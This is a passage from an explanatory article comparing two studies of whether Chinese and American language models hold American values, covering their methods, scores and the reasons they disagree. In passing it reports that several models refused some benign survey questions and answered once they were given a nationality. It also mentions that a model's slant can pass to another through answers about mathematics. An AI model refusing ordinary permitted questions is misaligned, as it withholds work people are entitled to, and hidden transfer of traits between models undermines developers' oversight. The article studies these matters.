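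The models' own writing was also mostly in American English when they were given an ordinary English prompt. Asking for British English shifted their writing towards it but didn't always remove the American preference.

### American values in Chinese models

Chinese developers have no special access to X, so their models are another test of whether an American slant depends on that access. Two recent studies of these models seem to contradict each other. Both deal with values, so they concern ethnocentric rather than geocentric output.

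*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the survey answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of people in China and the United States. The first survey has 36 statements about morality, including one on whether children should learn to be loyal to their country. The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or the death penalty are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. The human ratings came from about 500 people in each country for the first survey and more than 2,300 in each for the second.

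The similarity scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model and a person gave the same pattern of high and low ratings. All 20 models were more similar to the Americans than to the Chinese. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity was about 0.30 higher for Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese made only a small difference.

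The World Values Survey result depends largely on a few questions. Like the Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and beating children as less justifiable. The main comparison omits five models that refused to answer some questions, although three of them, Claude Opus 4, ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4o, answered when the researchers assigned them a nationality.

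The morality survey is harder to interpret because even the Chinese respondents' average ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Part of the models' American leaning on this survey may therefore come from the comparison method. Haslett and colleagues checked this and found a much larger gap for every model than for the Chinese average, so the method can't explain the whole result.

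Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached a different conclusion. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. They scored the answers on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power, and compared them with published scores for the United States and China. On all six, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two countries. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

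Both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't explain why they disagree. The more likely reason is that Negru and colleagues used only the statements on which the two groups of models responded differently for this comparison, while Haslett and colleagues kept the questions on which the models agreed.

Chinese models can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people overall and still differ from American models in the expected direction. Suppose Chinese and American models judge 100 statements. On 90 of them, both groups give the answer more typical of Americans, and on the other 10, each group gives the answer typical of its own country. A comparison based on all 100 would correctly find that the Chinese models are much closer to Americans, while a comparison based on the 10 would correctly find that each group follows its own country.

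The second study also has weaknesses. It used GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models to assign each statement to cultural dimensions and to determine how agreement with it should be scored, so the same kinds of model were used both to create the test and as its subjects. Human annotators checked a sample and confirmed about 95 per cent of the assignments, but often disagreed with one another about the scores. In the main comparison, the American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so language could have produced the difference between them. Negru and colleagues report that the models' values changed little between languages, which makes this less likely.

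Neither study can show where the American values came from, since the companies don't publish their training data. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the large amount of English text on the web is one cause. Another may be training that teaches models to be harmless, because the Americans and the models both gave especially high ratings to statements about caring for others. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on text generated by American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this, and the experiment with American survey groups showed that a model can pass on some of its slant even through answers about mathematics.
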